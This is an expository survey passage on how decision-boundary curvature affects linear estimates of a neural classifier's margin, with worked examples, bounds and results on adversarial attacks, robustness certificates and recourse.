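# Decision-boundary curvature and the validity of linear margin estimates

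## Margins, linear estimates and three kinds of curvature

The linear margin estimate is a quick way to estimate how far an input lies from a classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. It divides the gap between two of the classifier's scores by the rate at which that gap changes as the input moves. The estimate is exact if the scores are straight-line functions of the input. A neural network's scores are not straight-line functions, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where an input is a picture represented as a long list of pixel values and distance is measured between two such lists.

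### Scores, boundaries and attacks

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The cross-entropy is close to zero when that probability is close to 1.

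The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie, and the margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point of that boundary. Confusingly, the literature also uses "margin" for the "logit margin", a gap between two outputs. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the two. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* and add that a deep network's output gap can be computed exactly, while computing the input distance exactly is intractable.

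Distance is measured with a norm. The l2 norm is straight-line length. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, so with an l-infinity budget of 4, every pixel in an image with values from 0 to 255 can change by up to 4. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong, and the alteration is called a perturbation. A correctly classified input has an adversarial example with a perturbation of a given size only if its margin is no larger than that size.

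Two common attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back into the permitted range whenever it leaves. Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed by an attack, and adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack of bounded size.

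How much the two attacks differ depends on the network. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with an l-infinity budget of 4. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. In the original network, a single gradient step missed many errors within the budget, so the gradient at an image predicted the loss nearby poorly. In the retrained network, one step found almost as many errors as twenty.

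### The linear margin estimate

Let the score difference s(x) be the logit of a rival class minus the logit of the correct class. It is negative at a correctly classified input, zero where the two classes tie, and positive once the rival has overtaken. The gradient ∇s(x) points in the direction in which s rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. If s kept rising at the same rate, it would reach zero after a distance of

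|s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖

and this is the linear margin estimate. With several rival classes there is one such number for each, and the smallest is the one to keep, because the margin runs to the nearest boundary.

For distances in another norm, only the denominator changes. Elsayed and colleagues prove that the smallest change δ satisfying a·δ = b has lp size |b| / ‖a‖q, where q = p/(p − 1) and the lq norm is called the "dual" of the lp norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l-infinity distances use the l1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute slopes) and l1 distances use its l-infinity norm (the largest absolute slope). The l1 norm appears in the l-infinity case because changing every coordinate by ε can raise a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

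A small example shows the arithmetic. Take inputs with two coordinates and two classes, A and B, with logits

- A: 6 − x₁ − x₂
- B: 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4

and suppose the input (1, 0.5) belongs to class A. Its logits are 4.5 and −0.5, so the classifier is right and s = −5. In general s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, whose gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5. The estimate is 5/5 = 1. Moving a distance of 1 along the gradient leads to (1.6, 1.3), where both logits equal 3.1. That is a tie, and no tie is closer, since the boundary is a straight line and the step meets it at a right angle. In the l-infinity norm the distance is 5/7, about 0.71, reached by moving both coordinates equally. In the l1 norm it is 5/4, reached by moving x₂ alone.

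Three distances that coincide here can differ when the score is curved. Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, distinguishes the linear estimate, the ray distance and the margin. The ray distance is the distance from x to the first zero of s along the gradient direction at x, and the margin is the shortest distance from x to the boundary. The ray distance is never smaller than the margin, because the margin is the minimum over all directions, including the ray's. The estimate can be larger or smaller than either.

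### Curvature of the loss, of the score and of the boundary

"Curvature" in this literature means at least three things, and a network can have one without the others. All three are based on an input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input (not the weights), which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves.

Score curvature is how fast the gradient of s changes. In the example it is zero and the boundary is straight, but the loss still curves. With two classes the cross-entropy is log(1 + eˢ), and its second derivative in the gradient direction is 25·p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to class B. This is about 0.17 at the input (1, 0.5) and 6.25 on the boundary. So the gradient of the loss can change a great deal between the input and the boundary even when the score is linear and the boundary is straight.

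As a result, putting the loss into the formula in place of the logits can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. At (1, 0.5) the loss is 0.0067 and its gradient has length 0.033, while at a tie the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Dividing the difference between the two losses by the gradient length gives a distance of about 20.5, although the true distance is 1. The decisions are the same, but the estimate is too large because the loss is very flat where the network is confident and steepens towards the boundary.

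The loss minus log 2 is a score rescaling, meaning an increasing transformation of s that keeps zero at zero and so leaves every decision unchanged. Yueksel shows that rescalings preserve the ray distance but can change both the estimate and the score curvature along the ray, and that some rescaling can give the estimate any positive value. Only multiplying s by a positive constant preserves the estimate at every input. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of score, and here it is computed from logits unless stated otherwise.

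Boundary curvature is how sharply the decision boundary itself bends, and it does belong to the decisions alone. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, define it at a boundary point z, along a direction v tangent to the boundary, as

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

where F is the difference between two classes' scores and H its Hessian. The division by the gradient's length is what removes the scale of the score. A boundary in a space of n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, the values of κ along the mutually perpendicular directions in which it bends most and least. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, derive and compute these for trained image networks. They subtract the rival's score from the correct class's, the reverse of s, so that positive curvature means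 a boundary that bows in towards the input and negative curvature one that bows away from it.

A circle shows the difference between score curvature and boundary curvature. Suppose the correct class occupies the disc of radius 2 around the origin and s(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4. At the input (1, 0), the score difference is −3 and the gradient has length 2, so the linear estimate is 1.5, while the margin is 1. Replacing s by √(s + 4) − 2, the distance from the origin minus 2, leaves the disc and its boundary curvature of magnitude 1/2 (one over the radius) unchanged. But the new score rises at a constant rate along the ray from the origin through the input, so the estimate is exactly 1. The first estimate was wrong because the gradient of s changes between the input and the boundary, not because the boundary is curved.

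### Why a ReLU network looks perfectly flat up close

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The rest of such a network, up to the logits, is typically linear too, so the network computes one linear function of its input as long as no unit switches between on and off. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) use the term "activation pattern" for the list of which units are on, and show that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided region with no dents. The gradient is constant inside each region, so the input Hessian of the logits is zero everywhere except at the creases where two regions meet.

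The loss can still curve within a linear region, because softmax and cross-entropy are smooth, curved functions of the linear logits, as *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) restates the closed form of the loss's Hessian as W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, where the columns of W are the gradients of the logits and p contains the softmax probabilities. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex within each region.

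A zero Hessian would make the linear estimate reliable if the linear regions were large. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes a theorem that a step very slightly longer than |score| / ‖gradient‖ produces an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier, provided that the linear region around the input extends far enough and the true class does not change on the way. In practice the regions are small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and measured the distance from 10,000 sampled points to the nearest crease between regions. Throughout training, this distance stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, which is between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with three hidden layers of 64 units.

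A single crease can make the linear estimate wrong. Suppose a score difference along a ray starts at −1 with slope 1, and the slope changes to 3 at distance 0.5. The second derivative at the start is zero and the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 1, but the score difference reaches zero at about 0.67. Comparing the slope at the start with the slope at distance 0.1 gives a curvature of zero, while comparing it with the slope at distance 1 gives an average curvature of 2. Both measurements are correct, so a curvature figure for a ReLU network means little unless its author states the distance over which it holds.

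Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) subtract the loss gradient at the input from the gradient a finite step h away and divide by h, choosing h to match the neighbourhood in which attacks operate. Paiton and colleagues, and also Yueksel, use smooth activation functions so that second derivatives exist. This changes the network under study, although Paiton and colleagues report little effect on accuracy. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) keep the network unchanged. They average its output over random Gaussian perturbations of the input, then take the Hessian of the averaged function. Averaging the Hessians of the original function would not work, because they are all zero. In high dimensions nearly all Gaussian perturbations have about the same length, so the width of the Gaussian sets the radius at which the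 curvature holds.

### What people use the estimate for

The linear estimate is attractive because it needs only one gradient, which standard backpropagation computes in a single backward pass. Searching along the ray for the true crossing took Yueksel 189 evaluations of the network per input, and even that search finds the ray distance rather than the margin.

Elsayed and colleagues build a training loss on the linear estimate. For each training input, the loss is zero if the estimate exceeds a target γ and otherwise grows with the shortfall, so training pushes the boundary away from the data. On their hardware, this made training 20% to 60% slower than with cross-entropy alone, even with shortcuts such as treating the gradient's length as a constant when updating the weights. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the same approximation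 to predict how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data.

The other main use of linear estimates is measuring robustness. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) takes the step that would reach the boundary if the classifier were linear, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. On a two-class problem, the first step is exactly the linear margin estimate, but one step may not reach the boundary. The norm of the total perturbation is used as a measure of the margin. On one CIFAR-10 network it averaged 2.3% of the norm of the image, compared with 12% for perturbations found with FGSM, so the choice of method can change a network's apparent robustness about fivefold. In Yueksel's setting, a person rejected by a classifier, for a loan say, can use the same number as advice on how far to change their details to be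 accepted.

Overestimating the margin has different consequences from underestimating it. An estimate that is too large makes a network look safer than it is, and a training loss based on it stops enlarging the margin too soon. An estimate that is too small only makes the network look fragile. For the rejected applicant, an underestimate is worse, because too short a step leaves them rejected, while too long a step wastes effort. The size and direction of the error depend on how the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. Under gradient masking, the gradient does not lead to nearby misclassified inputs at all. For any trained network, we therefore need to know how close the estimate is to the true distance and, where it is wrong, whether it is too large or too small.

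## How curvature changes the linear estimate

The linear margin estimate is inaccurate when the slope of the score difference changes between the input and the boundary. If the slope gets steeper, the score difference reaches zero closer to the input and the estimate is too large. If it gets shallower, the score difference reaches zero farther away or not at all.

### The error along the gradient ray

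Write m for |s(x)|, a for the length of the gradient at x, and k for the second derivative of s at x along the gradient direction. At a distance t along the ray, s is approximately

−m + at + kt²/2

If k = 0, this reaches zero at m/a, which is the linear estimate. Otherwise the quadratic formula puts the first zero at

(a/k)(√(1 + 2km/a²) − 1) = (m/a) · 2/(1 + √(1 + 2km/a²))

The right-hand side is the estimate times a correction factor that depends only on km/a². The slope changes by k per unit of distance, so over the estimated distance m/a it changes by km/a, and km/a² is that change as a fraction of the starting slope. Multiplying s by a positive constant does not change km/a².

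Take m = a = 1, so that the estimate is 1. If k = 0.5, the true crossing is at 0.83 and the estimate is about 21% too large. If k = −0.3, the crossing is at about 1.225 and the estimate is too small. If k = −0.6, there is no crossing, because the quadratic peaks at s = −0.17, at a distance of 1.67.

When k is negative, the crossing is at most twice as far away as the linear estimate. It reaches that distance at km/a² = −1/2, and for more negative values there is no crossing. When k is positive, the estimate can be too large by any factor. For example, the crossing is at half the estimated distance when km/a² = 4 and at a fifth of it when km/a² = 40.

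The linear estimate is also one step of Newton's method, which looks for a zero of a function by following the tangent line to its zero and repeating from there. Yueksel uses this to bring in the classical result that a Newton step that starts below a root lands past it if the function is convex (bends upwards) and short of it if the function is concave. The attack DeepFool repeats such steps, and for two classes Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify it as Newton's method for a problem with more unknowns than equations.

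Repeating the step corrects an underestimate but not an overestimate. With k = −0.3, successive Newton steps along the ray reach 1, 1.214 and 1.225, approaching the boundary from the near side. With k = 0.5, the first step reaches 1, already past the boundary at 0.83, and DeepFool stops there because the label has changed. The algorithm also multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, since steps that converge on the boundary may never cross it. With k = 0.5, this slightly increases the overshoot.

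### When the curvature itself changes

A network's score is not exactly quadratic, so k can change along the ray. Let d = m/a be the estimate and let M be a limit on how fast the second derivative of s changes with distance. At the distance d the terms −m and at cancel, which leaves

s at the estimated point = kd²/2 + R, with |R| ≤ Md³/6

The estimated point is past the boundary if k is greater than Md/3 and still on the original side if k is less than −Md/3. Between those values, k alone does not determine which side the point is on. To leading order, the step lands on the other side exactly when k is zero or positive, which Yueksel calls the signed-curvature criterion.

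The criterion can fail for a cubic score, such as s = −1 + t + 0.05t² − 0.1t³ along the ray. At the start k is positive (0.1), but the second derivative falls by 0.6 per unit of distance and soon becomes negative. At the estimated distance of 1 the score is −0.05, so the step falls short of the boundary. Because Md/3 is 0.2, k lies inside the undecided band.

Yueksel also bounds the error from both sides. If 4|k|d ≤ a and 8Md² ≤ a, the ray crosses the boundary exactly once within a distance of 2d, and that crossing is within 8Md³/(3a) of the zero of the quadratic. The first condition keeps km/a² between −1/4 and 1/4, which excludes all three curved examples above.

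The bound is loose at the edge of its range, where 8Md² = a and the allowance is d/3. Even at km/a² = 1/4, the correction for curvature is only about d/10, so the theorem does not determine whether the linear estimate is too large or too small. It determines this only if the curvature changes slowly. A sharper version in Yueksel's supplement reduces the allowance towards Md³/(6a), a sixteenth of the original, as k and M become small.

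### The sign that helps recourse harms robustness

When k is positive, the boundary is closer than the linear estimate. The recommended change is therefore enough for a rejected applicant seeking recourse (a change that reverses the decision), but an adversarial example also exists at a smaller distance than the estimate. One of Yueksel's training penalties pushes k above a positive target, and nearly all the rejected applicants in the shallow tests then cross the boundary in one step. A robustness test that used the linear estimate on those networks would overstate the ray distance for the same inputs.

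The reverse does not hold. Negative k does not make the estimate safe for robustness, because the margin is the shortest distance in any direction and k describes only one. Consider

s(x₁, x₂) = −1 + x₁ − 0.15x₁² + 1.5x₂²

at the origin. The gradient is (1, 0), so m = a = 1 and k = −0.3, as before, and the ray distance is about 1.225. But the score bends strongly upwards in the x₂ direction, which the gradient at the origin does not reveal. The nearest boundary points are about 0.75 away, at x₁ = 0.30 and x₂ = ±0.69. The estimate of 1 is too small for the ray and too large for the margin.

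In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) prove that the ray distance cannot be too far from the margin for inputs close to the boundary, provided the score is smooth and its gradient never vanishes on the boundary. For such inputs, the gradient at the input points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary around that point stays inside a thin slab. The gradient ray therefore must hit the boundary, at a distance of at most 2cos α times the margin, where α is the largest allowed angle between the two gradients and must be less than 45°.

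How close an input must be to the boundary for the theorem to apply depends on curvature. For a factor of about 1.46, the theorem covers every input whose margin is below roughly 0.13 times the smallest gradient length divided by the largest Hessian norm (the greatest curvature in any direction), both taken over a neighbourhood of the boundary. Doubling the Hessian norm halves this limit. Because 2cos α never falls below √2, the theorem always allows the ray distance to be 41% larger than the margin, even though the two converge as the input approaches a smooth boundary.

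### A lower bound that covers every direction

For robustness, the useful quantity is a distance within which no direction leads to the boundary. We can derive one from a limit on the curvature. Suppose that the second derivative of s is at most K in every direction at every point of a ball around x. Moving a distance r in any direction raises s by at most ar because of the gradient and at most Kr²/2 because of the curvature. So s is at most −m + ar + Kr²/2, and this is negative as long as r is less than

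(a/K)(√(1 + 2Km/a²) − 1)

The margin is at least this large if the ball's radius is too. For m = a = 1, the bound is 0.95 when K = 0.1, 0.73 when K = 1 and 0.36 when K = 10. For large K, it shrinks roughly like √(2m/K) and depends little on the gradient.

This is the formula for the crossing on the ray with K in place of k. K is much harder to obtain because it has to hold for all directions at all points of the ball, while k comes from one direction at one point. In the two-dimensional example above, K is 3 and the bound is 0.55, below the true margin of 0.75.

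Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) prove the bound for any lp norm in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. In their version, a is the dual norm of the gradient and K limits how fast the gradient changes, measured in the same pair of norms. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) contains a similar bound that uses the Hessian norm in a ball around the input. Each rival class has its own bound, and the smallest applies. Curvature can also change which rival is nearest. If rival A has a linear estimate of 1 and no curvature, and rival B has an estimate of 1.1 with a = k = 1, B's boundary is nearer along the ray, at 0.79.

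Entesari and colleagues add an upper bound. If K also limits how fast the score can bend downwards, and 2Km ≤ a², then a step along the gradient is certain to reach the boundary within

(a/K)(1 − √(1 − 2Km/a²))

With m = a = 1 and K = 0.1, the margin lies between 0.95 and 1.06, so the linear estimate is within about 6% of it. With K = 1, there is no upper bound on the margin, because the score could level off before it reached zero.

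A simpler guarantee, that the margin is at least m/L, uses only the steepest slope L of the score near x. Entesari and colleagues work out when the curvature bound is better. For m = a = 1 and L = 2, the slope-based guarantee is 0.5, and the curvature bound is at least as good if K is at most 4. For larger K, the slope-based guarantee is better, even though the curvature bound also uses the gradient at x.

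Both guarantees depend on having a good K. Entesari and colleagues compute K recursively for a layered network. If g is the first part of the network and f is the rest, then in the l2 norm the curvature limit of the whole network is at most the curvature limit of g times the slope limit of f, plus the curvature limit of f times the square of the slope limit of g. Squaring the slope limit makes these curvature limits grow quickly with depth. A ReLU network has no finite K over a region that contains an upward crease, because the gradient jumps there, so the method needs smooth activation functions.

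Singla and Feizi (2020, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*) bound the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian and use convex optimization to search for the nearest boundary point. When the search ends on the boundary, the distance to that point is the exact margin rather than a lower bound. This happened for 44%, 23% and 20% of inputs on MNIST networks with two, three and four layers. They warn that the guarantee becomes useless when the bounds are much larger than the true eigenvalues, which is common for deep networks trained without a curvature penalty.

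### What one value and one gradient cannot settle

Yueksel proves that no formula using only m and a, the two numbers in the linear estimate, can correct that estimate for both signs of curvature. Two scores can have the same value and gradient at x but second derivatives of +K and −K along the ray. A rule that uses only the value and gradient must give the same answer for both, although their crossings are at least Km²/a³ apart.

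For m = a = 1 and K = 0.3, the crossings are at 0.88 and 1.225. To guarantee success, a recourse rule has to recommend a change of at least 1.225, which is at least 0.34 more than a person whose score bends upwards needs. The same two scores limit robustness estimates, because each boundary in Yueksel's construction is flat and at right angles to the gradient, so the distance along the ray equals the margin. A rule that never overstates the margin has to report at most 0.88, which understates the larger margin by at least 0.34.

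These two crossings are the lower and upper bounds of the previous section, so the value, the gradient and K alone cannot guarantee a narrower interval. This limit is for the worst case, and a fixed correction factor could still work well on average if most inputs in a dataset had curvature of the same sign. It would not give a guarantee for any single input.

One more evaluation of the network makes the estimate much more accurate. Evaluating s at the estimated point and multiplying the result by 2/d² gives an average curvature over the step, which differs from k by at most Md/3. The quadratic with this curvature has a zero close to the true crossing. Under Yueksel's assumptions, the remaining error is at most 4M|k|d⁴/a² + 4M²d⁵/(3a²). This is much smaller than the d³ error from computing k itself at x, because the quadratic now agrees with the score at both ends of the step. Yueksel also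 proves that no deterministic rule with one extra evaluation and the same knowledge can achieve an error of smaller order, though the constants in the two halves of the proof differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

This correction also works where second derivatives are useless. In the introduction's example of a single crease, where the slope rises from 1 to 3 on the way to the boundary, the score at the estimated point is +1. This gives an average curvature of 2 and a corrected crossing at 0.62, compared with a linear estimate of 1 and a true distance of 0.67. The corrected value still only estimates the distance along the ray, so it would miss a nearer boundary in another direction.

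### The quadratic model of the loss

The best-known result connecting curvature and robustness is Theorem 1 of *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work with the loss instead of the score difference. Let c be the gap between the loss at x and the loss at which the label changes (log 2 for two classes), g the gradient of the loss, and ν the largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian, with ν positive. They assume that the loss near x is exactly quadratic and ask for the smallest perturbation r* that closes the gap. Its length satisfies

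(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

where u is the direction of greatest curvature, a vector of length 1.

The lower bound has the same form as the one derived above, with the loss in place of the score. The upper bound comes from moving only along u. The distance to the threshold in that direction can be computed exactly, and the smallest perturbation cannot be longer. The two bounds coincide if the gradient g points along u, since |g·u| then equals ‖g‖, but the upper bound is loose if the angle between g and u is large.

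On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment |g·u|/‖g‖ over 1,000 test images. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples, while two random directions in the same space would have an alignment of about 0.02. With ‖g‖ = c = ν = 1, the lower bound is 0.73 at either alignment, and the upper bound is 1.05 at 0.43 and 0.78 at 0.90. The bounds are therefore much tighter for the retrained network.

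Both bounds fall as ν rises with g and c held fixed, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that low curvature improves robustness. The conclusion is sound for a quadratic loss. For a real network, however, the lower bound needs a limit on curvature all the way from x to the boundary, and ν describes the Hessian only at x.

The linear classifier from the introduction has a margin of 1 at the input (1, 0.5). The loss gradient there is perfectly aligned with the direction of greatest curvature, so the theorem's two bounds coincide at 2.68. This is closer to the margin than the linear estimate on the loss, but it is still far too large, so the supposed lower bound exceeds the margin. The bound fails because the loss curves much more sharply near the boundary, as the softmax comes out of saturation. Replacing ν with the curvature at the boundary, 6.25, gives a lower bound of 0.46, which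 is correct but less than half the margin.

The theorem is informative if a network's loss is close to quadratic over the relevant distances. This can be the case, but the Hessian at the input cannot confirm it. The finite-step measurements that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use help only partly, because they give the average curvature over the step, which may be lower than the maximum.

### Bent scores and bent boundaries

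None of the formulas so far contains the curvature of the boundary itself. A disc like the one in the introduction, now with radius 1, makes the difference clear. Let r be the distance from the centre and place the input at r = 0.5, so that the margin is 0.5. The four scores below are rescalings of one another:

| Score s | m | a | k | Linear estimate | Zero of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
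| r − 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| r² − 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| r⁴ − 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.88 | 0.64 |
| log r | 0.69 | 2 | −4 | 0.35 | none |

The boundary is the same circle in every row, with a curvature of magnitude 1, but the linear estimate varies more than fivefold. The quadratic correction is exact for r² − 1 because that score is itself quadratic. It works poorly for log r because the quadratic never reaches zero, although the score reaches zero at a distance of 0.5.

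The reason is that score curvature along the ray and boundary curvature come from different parts of the Hessian. Paiton and colleagues compute boundary curvatures with the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the boundary bends along the directions tangent to it. The error of the linear estimate depends instead on the second derivative along the gradient, which is at right angles to those directions. If ψ is an increasing function, the Hessian of the rescaled score ψ(s) is

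ψ′(s) · H + ψ″(s) · ∇s∇sᵀ

The last term adds curvature along the gradient but not in the tangent directions. On the boundary, ψ′ multiplies both the tangential curvature and the length of the gradient, so it cancels in their ratio. Rescaling the score therefore changes k but not the shape of the boundary.

Yueksel's family of rescalings replaces s with (eᵇˢ − 1)/b, where b is a nonzero constant. At an input with m = a = 1, the new estimate is (eᵇ − 1)/b, which is 0.32 for b = −3, 1.72 for b = 1 and 6.36 for b = 3. Varying b can produce any positive estimate. The new k is e⁻ᵇ(k + b), so a suitable b can also give it either sign. On three tabular datasets, rescalings of this kind made the one-step recommendation succeed for anywhere from none to all of the rejected people.

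A convex rescaling (ψ″ ≥ 0) never shortens the estimate at a correctly classified input, and it can turn a negative k positive but not the reverse. A training method that changes k may therefore have rescaled the score as well as changed the geometry around the data, and k alone cannot separate the two effects. The ray distance can, because rescaling does not change it.

Rescaling the score can also improve the linear estimate. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for any two-class classifier with closed decision regions, there is a score that makes the same decisions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. This score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The linear estimate is exact for it, however sharply the boundary bends, as in the first row of the table. But this doesn't make the margin easier to find, because computing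 the score requires already knowing the margin.

The score with the best estimate does not always give the best guarantee. In the disc, r² − 1 has a curvature of 2 in every direction, and the lower bound with K = 2 is 0.5, the exact distance. The score r − 1 has no curvature along the ray, but its curvature across the ray is 1/r, which grows without limit towards the centre, so the largest radius that the curvature argument can guarantee from this score is about 0.29.

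## The view that classifiers are nearly linear close to data

Some researchers think trained networks are nearly linear around real images. If they stay nearly linear as far as the boundary, the linear margin estimate is accurate. The idea began as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Later work supported it with measurements of the boundary's shape and theorems about networks with random weights.

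### Linearity as the cause of adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had first suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

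The argument starts with a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Changing every pixel by ε can raise this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than ε. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and weights of equal size, the effect is 784 times that of changing one pixel. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is about 28 times (the square root of 784) that of changing one pixel.

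Engineers design deep networks to be nearly linear because this makes training easier. ReLU and maxout units, for example, are piecewise linear. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An attack that is optimal for a linear score should therefore work on a deep network, and within an l-infinity budget that attack is FGSM. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved one image along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's ten logits. The logits were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

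The hypothesis also explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks. If every network resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce, they should all make similar mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave two shallow models adversarial examples that had fooled a deep maxout network. When the shallow model was also wrong, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a central point, did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

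This explanation requires much less linearity than an accurate linear margin estimate does. If FGSM succeeds with a budget of 0.25, the margin is at most 0.25 in the l-infinity norm, whether the score rises steadily or steepens along the way. For example, FGSM fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the introduction on most images but missed many errors that PGD found.

### Two methods that use the linearization

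DeepFool recomputes the gradient after every step, so its linear approximation needs to be good only near the boundary. With several classes, it linearizes the boundary between the input's original class and each other class, which gives a flat-sided region around the input, and moves to the nearest side. It stops only when the label has changed, so the perturbation it returns is never shorter than the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation.

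DeepFool needed fewer than three steps in the original experiments. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's norm, compared with 2.4% for a much slower optimization method. On two ImageNet networks, its perturbations averaged 0.27% and 0.19%, compared with 3.5% and 4.7% for FGSM.

The small number of steps DeepFool takes doesn't establish that networks are nearly linear, because DeepFool also stops early when a steepening score makes it overshoot the boundary. Its agreement with the slower method is better evidence that its perturbations are close to the shortest, although the slower method can also miss nearer boundary points.

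The large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues depends more heavily on linearity because it trains on the estimate itself. It helps only if a larger estimate means a larger margin. Training can increase the estimate by moving the boundary away from the data, but also by rescaling the score without moving the boundary. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average estimate was about 100 after large-margin training and about 70 after ordinary training. This comparison cannot separate the two effects because it uses the same formula as the loss.

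Adversarial attacks give more independent evidence. Elsayed and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with adversarial examples made for a network trained with cross-entropy. At a budget of 0.1, the best large-margin network had 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for a network trained with cross-entropy. The attack does not use the gradients of the network under attack, so the improvement is not just a change in those gradients. However, the networks did better when the loss also enforced margins in the hidden layers, so the input-space estimate accounts for only part of the improvement.

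### Robustness in a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) used a different test of whether the boundary is flat. Let d now be the number of input dimensions, and suppose an attacker can use only perturbations from a random m-dimensional subspace. If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class is about √(d/m) times the margin.

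A random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space contains only part of the direction that leads straight to the boundary. The projection of a unit vector in that direction onto the subspace has length about √(m/d), so an attacker confined to the subspace has to travel about √(d/m) times as far. With m = d/100, the distance is about ten times the margin. With m = 1, which corresponds to random noise, it is about √d times the margin, or about 400 times for ImageNet images. This explains how a network can tolerate random noise and still have adversarial examples very close to its inputs.

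To extend the law to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define curvature with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and they keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest of these radii over the whole boundary. It is zero for a single plane and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. Unlike the curvature defined in the introduction, κ also depends on how close different parts of the boundary are to each other. For example, a class region between two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart has κ = 1, although neither plane bends.

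Their theorem says that the law still holds, up to a constant factor, if

κ × margin ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

where ζ is close to 1 when m is large. A short calculation shows where m/d comes from. An attacker in the subspace travels a distance L of about √(d/m) times the margin r. Over that distance the boundary can bend by about κL²/2, which is κr²d/(2m), and this is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d. The condition is strict. With m = d/100, the smallest ball must have a radius of about 500 times the margin.

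Fawzi and colleagues measured the distances for 1,000 images on each of four networks. The table shows the average ratio of the measured distance to the distance the law predicts.

| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
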